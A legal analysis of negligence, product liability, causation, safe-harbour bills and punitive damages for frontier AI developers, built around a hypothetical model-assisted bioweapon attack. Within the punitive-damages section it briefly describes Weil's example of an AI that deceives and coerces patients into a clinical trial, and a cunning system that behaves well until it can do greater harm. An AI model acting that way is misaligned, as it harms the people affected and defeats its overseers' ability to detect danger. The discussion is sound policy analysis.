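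Compliance with a safety law does not generally rule out negligence, mainly because the law usually sets a minimum for a whole industry, and that minimum can go out of date. In a New Mexico case published by NMOneSource, a landlord's balcony railings had gaps of just under nine inches, the maximum that the building code allowed when the apartments were built in 1982. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury on negligence per se but let it consider ordinary negligence, so compliance did not end the case. The jury found for the landlord, and his compliance may well have helped him win.

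Compliance is a much weaker defence if the defendant knows that the legal standard is inadequate. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), a four-year-old girl was severely burned when her cotton pyjamas caught fire. The fabric had passed the federal flammability test, but Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld $1 million in punitive damages against the manufacturer because there was evidence that it knew how dangerous the fabric was. A developer would be in a similar position if its model passed a required test while its own scientists were warning that the test misses the danger.

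Courts sometimes treat compliance as decisive. The commentary to the product liability Restatement suggests doing so when the rule is recent, addresses the specific issue in the case and came from a thorough process that drew on real expertise. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave aspirin to her baby, who suffered brain damage. The label warned about Reye's syndrome, but only in English. California's Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer. Federal and state law required the warning only in English, and the court thought legislatures and agencies were better able than courts to decide which languages a label needs.

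The state disclosure laws are recent, but they do not address whether the developer should have released the model, which is the issue in the 80 victims' case. California and New York decided what a developer must publish before a release, whereas the aspirin regulations specified the very warning that the mother said was inadequate. Compliance would be a strong answer if the victims complained that the developer had published too little about its tests. Since they complain about the release itself, compliance shows only that the developer was conscientious about its other duties.

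Section 16 also protects a defendant that could not have taken a precaution without breaking the law. This will not help the developer either, because no disclosure law stops it from testing longer or delaying a launch.

### When a legislature drops a ban

The developer's lawyers could try a stronger argument based on the laws' history. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced a ban on unreasonably risky releases with disclosure duties, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The lawyers could say that the state considered forbidding such releases and decided to permit them, so a jury should not now forbid them.

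They would be right about the RAISE Act itself. Courts assume that a legislature does not mean to enact words it has deliberately removed, so no judge should read the ban back into the act. But the victims are relying on the common law, which the act does not change. The ban would have let the attorney general seek penalties before anyone was hurt, and a legislator could oppose that power and still expect a careless company to pay for a catastrophe. Others may have thought the ban unnecessary because negligence law already covered the same conduct. The US Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990) that a legislature's failure to act usually supports several inferences equally well, including that existing law already covers the matter.

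In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards, which it made after studying them, did not bar a claim against the manufacturer. The claim was brought by the husband of a woman who died after falling from a motorboat and being struck by its propeller. The case concerned preemption, but the reasoning also applies to compliance as a defence, because a regulator can decline to require a precaution of everyone without deciding that it is never reasonable.

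The argument is weaker still in California, where the legislature passed a similar ban and the governor vetoed it.

A compliance defence would be much stronger if New York had decided how much risk a release may carry. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, argues that courts are wrong to focus on how the legislature intended a statute to affect tort law. He says courts have their own reason to defer when the legislature has already settled the policy question that a tort case raises. New York settled what developers must disclose, but its findings call for "due care" without defining it, so courts have no legislative decision about acceptable risk to defer to.

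### The EU's code of practice

European law comes closer to addressing release. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must assess and reduce those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

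Signatories promise to examine at least four kinds of systemic risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each risk, a company must define in advance what would make that risk acceptable, normally by setting tiers of capability, and justify its choice. The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for the limits of the company's tests and safeguards. The company may release the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must address them, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market.

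A signatory to the code with inconclusive biology tests must therefore explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing for the chance that the tests missed something. It cannot proceed merely by publishing its doubts. The explanation is similar to what a negligence court would want to know, and victims would ask to see it. But the company chooses the criteria and decides whether the risk meets them, and the code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe.

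Signing the code has limited legal effect. Under the AI Act, a provider may rely on the code to show that it is meeting its duties until the EU adopts harmonised technical standards. Compliance with a harmonised standard will create a presumption that the provider has obeyed the law to the extent the standard covers it. The code creates no such presumption, and under its own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that does not sign can show compliance by other adequate means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must consider commitments under the code when it sets the amount.

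All of this concerns a company's relations with the regulator. The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws, so a national court hearing a claim for damages has to apply its own rules on fault. Section 823(2) of Germany's Civil Code, which resembles negligence per se, makes a person liable for culpably breaking a law meant to protect others. Victims suing under it would have to persuade a court that the AI Act's duties about systemic risk protect individuals and not only the public at large. The Act's code of practice is not a law under section 823(2), but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful developer does.

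### Europe's new product liability rules

The Commission tried to harmonise part of the law on fault in 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases it would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI system did. As Kierans and colleagues note, it defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law to protect interests such as life and physical integrity. The presumption would have applied only if the developer had breached a duty meant to protect against the damage that occurred, much as section 14 of the Restatement requires. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault is still governed mostly by national law.

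The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the hypothetical developer offered its model in Europe in February 2027, European victims could sue under it. They would have to prove that the model was defective and caused their injuries, but not that the developer was careless. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

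Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive treats compliance much as American law does. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective. The court does not presume that a product is free of defects because it meets every requirement. Compliance is a defence only if it caused the defect, and no law compels a developer to release a model it has doubts about.

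There is also a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, although countries may restrict it. An English decision under the previous directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that this defence would not help a developer whose tests were inconclusive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions at a time when no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court refused to apply the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection.

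The developer could distinguish the case because the blood service knew that the danger existed somewhere in its supply, while the developer does not know whether its model has the dangerous ability at all. But the test is what anyone could have discovered, not just this company, so the defence fails if a longer study with existing methods would have revealed the ability. The directive also covers knowledge that emerges while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs the model on its own servers would be judged against what scientists learned during the fourteen months before the attack.

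The victims' harder task is to show that the model was defective. A court has to consider a product's foreseeable uses, including misuse that is not unreasonable, but using a model to build a weapon is extremely unreasonable. The victims would argue that the public is entitled to expect effective safeguards against such misuse. If they succeeded, the developer could not reduce its liability to them because the attackers were also responsible.

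### Voluntary standards

In the United States, the best-known voluntary standard is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". They rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about tugs that lacked radios.

That decision supports only part of their claim. An expert could cite NIST's framework to explain what a careful developer would have done beyond the industry's custom. But a court that can reject an industry's custom can also reject a published standard. The standard is evidence, not binding law, and its weight depends on how closely it addresses the precaution in dispute.

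Much of NIST's framework is too general to settle a case about a particular release. It tells organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks, but expressly does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. The 80 victims could make more use of its advice that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. The developer would answer that its tests had not shown such a risk to be present, and that its safeguards managed whatever risk there was. The two sides would still disagree about what reasonable care requires when nobody knows whether a catastrophic risk is present.

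Compliance with a more specific standard can decide a case. Primerus (2017), a network of law firms, cites *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015). In that case, a federal court in Virginia ruled for a manufacturer without a trial because its product met a standard of the American National Standards Institute, a private body. A comparable standard for AI would have to specify, for example, which virology tests to run and what score should delay a release.

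Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests giving standards more force by statute. If a plaintiff showed that an AI agent had caused an injury by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless it proved that it had complied or had reasonable safeguards. His proposal concerns everyday harms from AI agents, but a similar rule for catastrophes would mean victims needed less of the expert evidence they will struggle to find. It would help them little where no accepted standard exists, as is still the case for many of the most dangerous capabilities.

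### A company's own framework

A developer's safety framework is also a voluntary standard, but it is a poor defence because the developer wrote it. If developers could define reasonable care for themselves, they could excuse almost any release by promising little. Following the framework still shows that the developer had a process and kept to it, which helps its defence somewhat if the process was sensible.

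A departure from the framework is more useful to the victims, but how useful depends on the state. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car on an emergency call collided with another driver, and California's Supreme Court held that the police department's own safety rules were admissible as evidence of what due care required. New York law is less favourable to victims. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a man returning to his seat in the dark fell on another member of the audience, and the ushers had not followed the opera house's own rules. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence where the rule demands more than ordinary care.

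New York's approach has a sensible purpose, because companies might otherwise avoid ambitious promises. But it makes victims prove that a second round of tests was reasonable before the developer's promise to run one can help their case much. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* points out that courts could use companies' published policies to decide what the industry's standard is, so victims could cite the policies of other developers. If four rivals all promise a second round, the developer will find it difficult to argue that its own promise went beyond the industry's standard.

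A developer that expects to miss a commitment may weaken its framework first. If it deletes the second round of tests a week before launch, it does not break its framework by skipping them. The public might learn of the deletion only after the release, because SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it. In a negligence case, the victims could still use the old version to show what the developer had recently thought appropriate, and they would ask what had changed in that week. A memo explaining that the test had turned out to be unreliable would help the developer's defence, while an email about a competitor's launch would badly damage it.

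Anthropic made a change of this kind in May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 protections. It amended its policy so that the security part of that standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Victims of an attack with a stolen copy could rely heavily on the timing. The 80 victims in the hypothetical case could not rely on a similar change, because it would concern the risk of theft, and their attackers were users of the released model.

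OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Announcing this policy in advance makes it look less opportunistic, but does not make the lower standard reasonable, because one developer's carelessness does not excuse another's.

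### Bills that would make compliance a shield

Legislatures can change the ordinary rule and make compliance a complete defence. Michigan did so in the 1990s, barring most product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs, but repealed the protection in a law that took effect in 2024. Three recent AI bills would have created safe harbours, which protect a defendant that meets stated conditions. None required a regulator to review the model as the FDA reviews a drug.

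| | California SB 813 | Federal RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Pass a private organisation's audits | Publish and update documents about its product | Publish a safety protocol and a report on the model |
| What it gets | A defence to claims for personal injury or property damage | Immunity for errors when professionals use the product for clients | Immunity for harm to 100 or more people, or $1 billion of property damage |
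| Protection against the 80 victims | Yes, if certified | No | No, unless property damage reached $1 billion |
| Outcome | Did not pass in 2025 | Not enacted by its planned start date, 1 December 2025 | Back in the Assignments Committee since May 2026 |

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, and Fathom promoted it. According to Haykel, the May 2025 version would have given developers an affirmative defence in California courts if they volunteered for rigorous audits of their precautions, including those against catastrophic threats. The attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify developers, and could have withdrawn an organisation's licence if it used obsolete methods or came under the industry's influence. The organisations could have withdrawn developers' certificates.

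The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is much narrower. It limits the immunity to errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses an AI product to serve a client (U.S. Congress, *S. 2081*, 2025). If a doctor relied on a model's mistaken advice, the patient could not sue the developer, provided the developer had published the required documents and had not been reckless. The bill would not protect a developer from lawsuits by victims of a biological attack, because the attackers would not be professionals serving clients.

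Illinois's SB 3444, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, was the only one of the three written specifically for catastrophes. Its exception for intentional or reckless harm would rarely have applied to a developer that ran tests, disclosed its doubts and added safeguards. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a company with a similar safety protocol could also have satisfied the bill's conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Signing the EU code could therefore have protected a developer from lawsuits in Illinois, although it does not do so in Europe.

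The threshold would have produced strange results. If the attack had killed or seriously injured 80 people and caused less than $1 billion of property damage, it would not have been a "critical harm", and the victims could have sued for negligence as usual. If the same attack had killed or seriously injured 100 people, none of them could have sued for negligence. With damages averaging $5 million per victim, the developer's potential liability would have risen to $495 million for 99 victims and then dropped to zero for 100.

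OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. It told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil told Munis that the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, as saying that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That figure probably overstates opposition to this bill, because the question as he described it left out the conditions for the exemption.

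OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes OpenAI's written testimony that it did not support the safe harbour and had merely been silent about it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the disclosure and audit bill that Illinois later enacted. SB 3444 missed a legislative deadline on 22 May. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee that day, and *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) records no action since.

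The best argument for safe harbours is that lawsuits may punish companies for investigating risks. A developer that cannot lose a negligence case has less reason to avoid a study that might reveal a danger, and may be more willing to let auditors see its work. It also knows what the law requires before a release, instead of learning from a jury years later. But immunity also gives a developer less reason to act on what a study reveals. Under SB 3444, a developer that found a worrying result and carelessly underestimated it would have owed nothing if the resulting disaster was large enough.

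SB 813 partly answers this objection, because an outside organisation would have examined the developer's precautions. But Haykel points out that certifying organisations would have depended on developers' fees and might have competed by being lenient. An audit could have become obsolete within weeks as models improved, and the attorney general might have lacked the expertise to notice. Participation was voluntary, so the most careless developers could have stayed out, although they would then have faced ordinary negligence claims without the defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may let compliance block lawsuits but advise caution, partly because an industry can influence one regulator more easily than many courts.

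A legislature could give certified developers less than immunity, for example by presuming that they took reasonable care and letting victims rebut that presumption with evidence that the auditors missed or never saw a warning. This would reward a company for submitting to scrutiny without shielding it from liability if the audit was bad.

A law that makes compliance a defence could also require compensation for victims in return. Kierans and colleagues admire the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators but combines the cap with insurance, so that people injured in an accident are compensated quickly. SB 3444 would have taken away victims' negligence claims without providing another source of compensation.

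## Proving causation and collecting damages after a catastrophe

Even if the 80 victims persuade a jury that the developer was careless, they still have to prove that its carelessness caused their injuries. Showing that the attackers used the model is not enough. Under the usual "but-for" test, jurors decide whether the attack would still have happened, or done as much harm, if the developer had taken the precaution it omitted. If the precaution would probably have made no difference, the developer owes nothing.

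### Whether the precaution would have worked

A precaution can be well worth taking even if it is unlikely to prevent a particular attack. In the invented figures for a reasonable release, a $5 million safeguard halves the risk, so a developer that omits it is probably careless. But without more evidence about how the attack happened, the victims can show only a 50% chance that the safeguard would have stopped it. That leaves the evidence evenly balanced, so they lose. A $200 million delay removes 80% of the risk, which is enough to prove causation, but the victims would struggle to show that reasonable care required such an expensive step.

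Plaintiffs have a stronger case if they can show that the developer should have both added the safeguard and released the model to vetted users first. Starting with vetted users removes 40% of the risk that remains after the safeguard, so the two precautions together cut the risk by 70% and cost $25 million. If the developer had taken both, the attack probably would not have happened.

A claim that the developer should have delayed release also has a timing problem. The attack came fourteen months after release. If the developer had waited three months and released the same model, the attackers would still have had eleven months to use it. The victims therefore have to show what the developer would have learned or changed while it waited. They might reply that a later attack would have injured different people, but courts are wary of arguments that rest on coincidences of time and place.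 In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (1899), a tree fell on a speeding tram that would not have been under the tree if it had kept to a lawful speed, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the speeding had not caused the accident.

Weil argues that the need to prove causation will often defeat claims against AI developers, because nobody can trace how a lack of testing led to a model's harmful answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when strict rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she died of a rare lung disease. Nobody could prove that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, had killed her. The Second Circuit held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens,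 a court may infer that the carelessness caused it.

That rule helps plaintiffs most when the carelessness is obvious. Ramakrishnan notes that courts tend to be more lenient on causation when the evidence of breach is strong. The hypothetical developer took real precautions, so the victims could expect less leniency than if it had cancelled its tests to meet a launch date.

A court could avoid the all-or-nothing result by awarding half the damages when a precaution had a 50% chance of working. Massachusetts's highest court did something similar in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor's failure to diagnose stomach cancer had reduced a patient's chance of survival. But it limited the rule to medical malpractice.

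### Help from other sources and other models

The developer will argue that the attackers could have found the same information elsewhere. The victims' best evidence is what the attackers had achieved without the model. If they had failed for a year and then succeeded within weeks of opening an account, jurors could reasonably conclude that the model made the difference. Published research does not prove that a particular group could have used it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed.

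The developer might also say that the attackers would have switched to a rival's model. This argument is weak as an excuse for carelessness but stronger on causation. Suppose the delay had an 80% chance of stopping the attackers from using this model successfully, but they would then have had a 50% chance of succeeding with a rival's. The delay would have prevented the attack only 40% of the time, so the victims would lose. But the argument holds only if the rival's model was good enough and the attackers could have beaten its safeguards too, and a court need not let jurors speculate about that without evidence.

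If the attackers used several models, each developer is usually a but-for cause. For example, one model might have helped them acquire materials and another solve a technical problem, and the attack needed both. The but-for test fails when either model alone gave enough help, since each developer can then argue that the attack would have happened without its model. Courts have long dealt with this problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed. Under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, each fire counts as a cause.

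In California, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would consider it to have contributed and that it was more than remote or trivial. The standard instruction usually adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the two tests mostly give the same answer, except in cases like the two fires.

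Investigators might know that the attackers used a chatbot but not which developer made it. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The 80 victims could invoke this rule only if they first proved that both developers had been careless. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) went further and divided liability for a harmful drug among its manufacturers according to market share. But those manufacturers had sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a developer's market share is weak evidence that its model helped the attackers.

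### Missing logs

Even a developer that runs its model on its own servers may have no record of what the attackers asked the model. It may have routinely deleted its logs months before the attack, or agreed with a business customer not to keep them. The victims would then depend on evidence from the attackers' devices, if the police recovered them, just as they would if the developer had published the model's weights.

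A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant records. In federal court, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company does not face this penalty for routinely deleting records before the attack.

Victims could also rely on *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. If reasonable care required the developer to monitor its users and it did not, the victims could argue that this failure both exposed them to the attack and deprived them of evidence.

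Privacy is a smaller obstacle. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI objected to handing over millions of users' conversations, and a judge ordered it to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The 80 victims need only the conversations of a few attackers.

### "Materially enabled" and "materially contributed"

SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act covered harm that a model "caused or materially enabled". California's SB 53 instead covers risks to which a model will "materially contribute". In ordinary usage, enabling something means making it possible, while contributing to it only means adding to it. If a model saved attackers two months on a weapon they could have built without help, it contributed to the attack but may not have enabled it.

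Under English law, a material contribution to harm may only need to be more than negligible. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from two sources of dust, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust it should have prevented had contributed more than negligibly to the disease. That dust had accumulated in his lungs, so the rule would not easily carry over to a single attack, which either happens or does not.

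The statutory phrases apply to the model, not to the developer's carelessness. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, quoted in Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, proposed instead that a developer share liability if its safety protocol fell short of best practices "in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe". That is closer to negligence, because the shortcoming itself must have contributed. None of these phrases replaces the but-for test in the victims' own lawsuit.

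### When a crime breaks the chain

Courts once held that a deliberate crime ended the responsibility of anyone who had made it easier. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car and a man lit a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he lit it carelessly, but not if he meant to start a fire.

Modern courts ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Section 34 of the Restatement limits liability in this way when someone else's independent act helps cause the harm, and section 19 confirms that the risk may be a crime. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock therefore cannot blame the burglar, since keeping burglars out was the reason to repair it. Similarly, if the developer should have added a filter to stop people from making biological weapons, preventing crimes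 like the attackers' was the reason to add it.

The Florida Supreme Court applied this kind of reasoning to a biological attack in *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites. Robert Stevens died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow alleged that a government laboratory had let someone steal the anthrax. The court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard against theft and misuse. The government later settled, so no court decided whether the laboratory's security had been careless or had caused the death.

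The developer would rely on two cases about fertiliser. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and the owner of the World Trade Center, bombed in 1993, sued companies whose fertiliser they said had gone into the bombs. Federal appeals courts rejected both claims, in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) and *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), partly because the bombers' crimes had broken the chain of causation. A general-purpose model, like fertiliser, has many honest uses, but the developer had tested for this particular crime, built safeguards against it, and could still have refused the attackers' requests. Its position is closer to that of the airlines after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims that the airlines had screened passengers carelessly, because screening is meant to stop hijackers.

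Even if the crime does not break the chain of causation, it can reduce what the developer pays. Under joint and several liability, a plaintiff may collect the whole judgment from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the others (AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). California limits this rule to economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. For pain, grief and similar harm, each defendant pays only in proportion to its fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury assigned 75% of the fault for a shooting outside a bar to the gunman and 20% to the bar.

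If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to the developer, and each victim's $5 million award included $3 million for pain and grief, the developer would owe each victim $2.6 million. Its total bill would fall from $400 million to $208 million, and the attackers would probably never pay the rest. A separate volume of the Restatement instead recommends full liability for anyone who failed to guard against the specific crime that happened. Under that rule, the developer would owe $400 million.

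### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

A leading developer could pay $400 million, but not the cost of the worst disasters its model might cause. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm. Its victims would collect at most 5% of their losses, and the company would lose no more if the harm were $5 trillion.

This limit weakens the company's incentive to take care. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would save society $5 billion on average but save the company only $250 million, so a company that cared only about its own money would not spend the $1 billion.

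Negligence law reduces the problem a little, because a company owes nothing if the court finds it was careful. Suppose the same precaution costs $400 million and would satisfy a jury. If the company had to pay for a disaster however careful it had been, the precaution would reduce its expected loss by only $250 million. Under negligence, the precaution removes the whole $500 million expected loss, so it is worth buying. Ramakrishnan makes this point with a similar example and adds that it gives a company's lawyers a reason to press for better safeguards. The incentive still disappears when adequate precautions cost more than $500 million, or when the company expects the same verdict whatever it does.

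Real developers may be richer than the hypothetical one. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's plan to go public, reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion loss. But the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and in a bankruptcy injured people could have to compete with its suppliers and lenders for its assets.

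A catastrophe might also destroy the courts, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue. The threat of an ordinary damages award therefore does least to prevent the worst outcomes.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before they materialise. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the developer had risked. His usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and, when it can't recruit enough patients honestly, deceives and coerces people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The system has revealed a dangerous tendency while the harm is still small enough for courts to handle, whereas a more cunning system might have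 behaved well until it could do far greater damage.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, *S*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the model.
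- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct.
- *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

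Under Weil's method, a developer whose model release creates a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would owe a millionth of the value the method places on extinction. That sum would be divided among the people the model injured in related ways.

The biological attack is the kind of near miss he has in mind. Suppose the release also carried a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion pandemic, so *N* is $1 billion. If the victims' $400 million is the only compensable harm, and all their injuries are equally related to the larger risk, each victim receives $5 million in compensation and $12.5 million in punitive damages. The punitive awards total $1 billion.

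That total is too low if the smaller attack was unlikely. If the attack had a 10% chance of happening when the model was released, the developer expected to pay only $100 million for a risk worth $1 billion. Using *expected* harm for *CT*, as the definition requires, corrects this by lowering *CT* to $40 million and raising the punitive awards to $10 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the model has actually done, which would bring the total back down to $1 billion.

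### Legal limits on punitive damages

Under current law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and victims would find it hard to prove either against a developer that took precautions. Weil would drop the requirement, but in practice that would probably take legislation.

The Constitution is a harder obstacle because a state legislature cannot change it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that when compensatory damages are substantial, a punitive award equal to them might be the limit. Weil's formula gives each victim 2.5 times the compensation on the smaller calculation and 25 times on the larger.

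Two other decisions bear on whether courts may count harm that never happened. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. That supports Weil. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also described the potential harm in earlier cases as potential harm *to the plaintiff*. Nearly all the harm in *N* would fall on people other than the plaintiff.

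Courts would also have to estimate *N*. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate whether the model is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. Rival experts would testify, and jurors would choose a figure. He thinks jurors' errors would matter little unless they were consistently too high or too low, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But the uncertainty that makes breach hard to judge would make the punitive award equally hard to calculate. If the developer's tests left the chance of a $1 trillion disaster anywhere between 0.001% and 1%, *N* could be anything from $10 million to $10 billion.

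### Preventing the warnings but not the catastrophe

A developer facing such awards might concentrate on preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits, for example by blocking clumsy requests from amateurs while doing little about skilled attackers. The formula partly guards against this. If a developer halves the small harms without reducing the uninsurable risk, *CT* halves, each remaining plaintiff's share doubles, and the expected bill stays the same. A developer avoids paying only if there are no small incidents at all, which could happen with the most dangerous kind of model, one that behaves well until it can do serious damage.

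Weil accepts that his proposal depends on how often near misses occur. Punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount a company can insure if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there are ten. In his AXRP interview, he put the largest available policies at around $10 billion, so the limits would be $10 trillion and $100 billion. If near misses are rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release.

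### Insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to examine the model beforehand, and can charge more or refuse cover if it finds the model too risky. Insurance would help people injured by a start-up with few assets. But a $10 billion policy covers only 1% of a $1 trillion loss. Insurance also does little for punitive damages, since California and New York generally forbid insurers to pay them.

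In comments on a draft report for California on frontier AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance without liability would not make companies pay for the harm they cause. A company that does not expect to owe victims damages has little liability to insure, and its insurer has little reason to push it to take precautions.

Insurers have been preparing to stop covering this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) describes one that removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies, and another that removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from product policies. The definition of generative AI quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out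 New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any model that is trained on data and can create content, so the exclusions for bodily injury would probably apply to the 80 victims' claims. The insurer Berkley has an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional errors.

In July 2026 nobody yet knew how many insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions. A lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some might cover the risk for a higher premium. Older policies that do not mention AI may cover AI-related losses by default. According to EconoFact, insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data and fear enormous losses.

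The largest developers have the same difficulty. Semafor reported that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. That is less than the $400 million the 80 victims might recover. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors in October that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had already failed to cover the full cost of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

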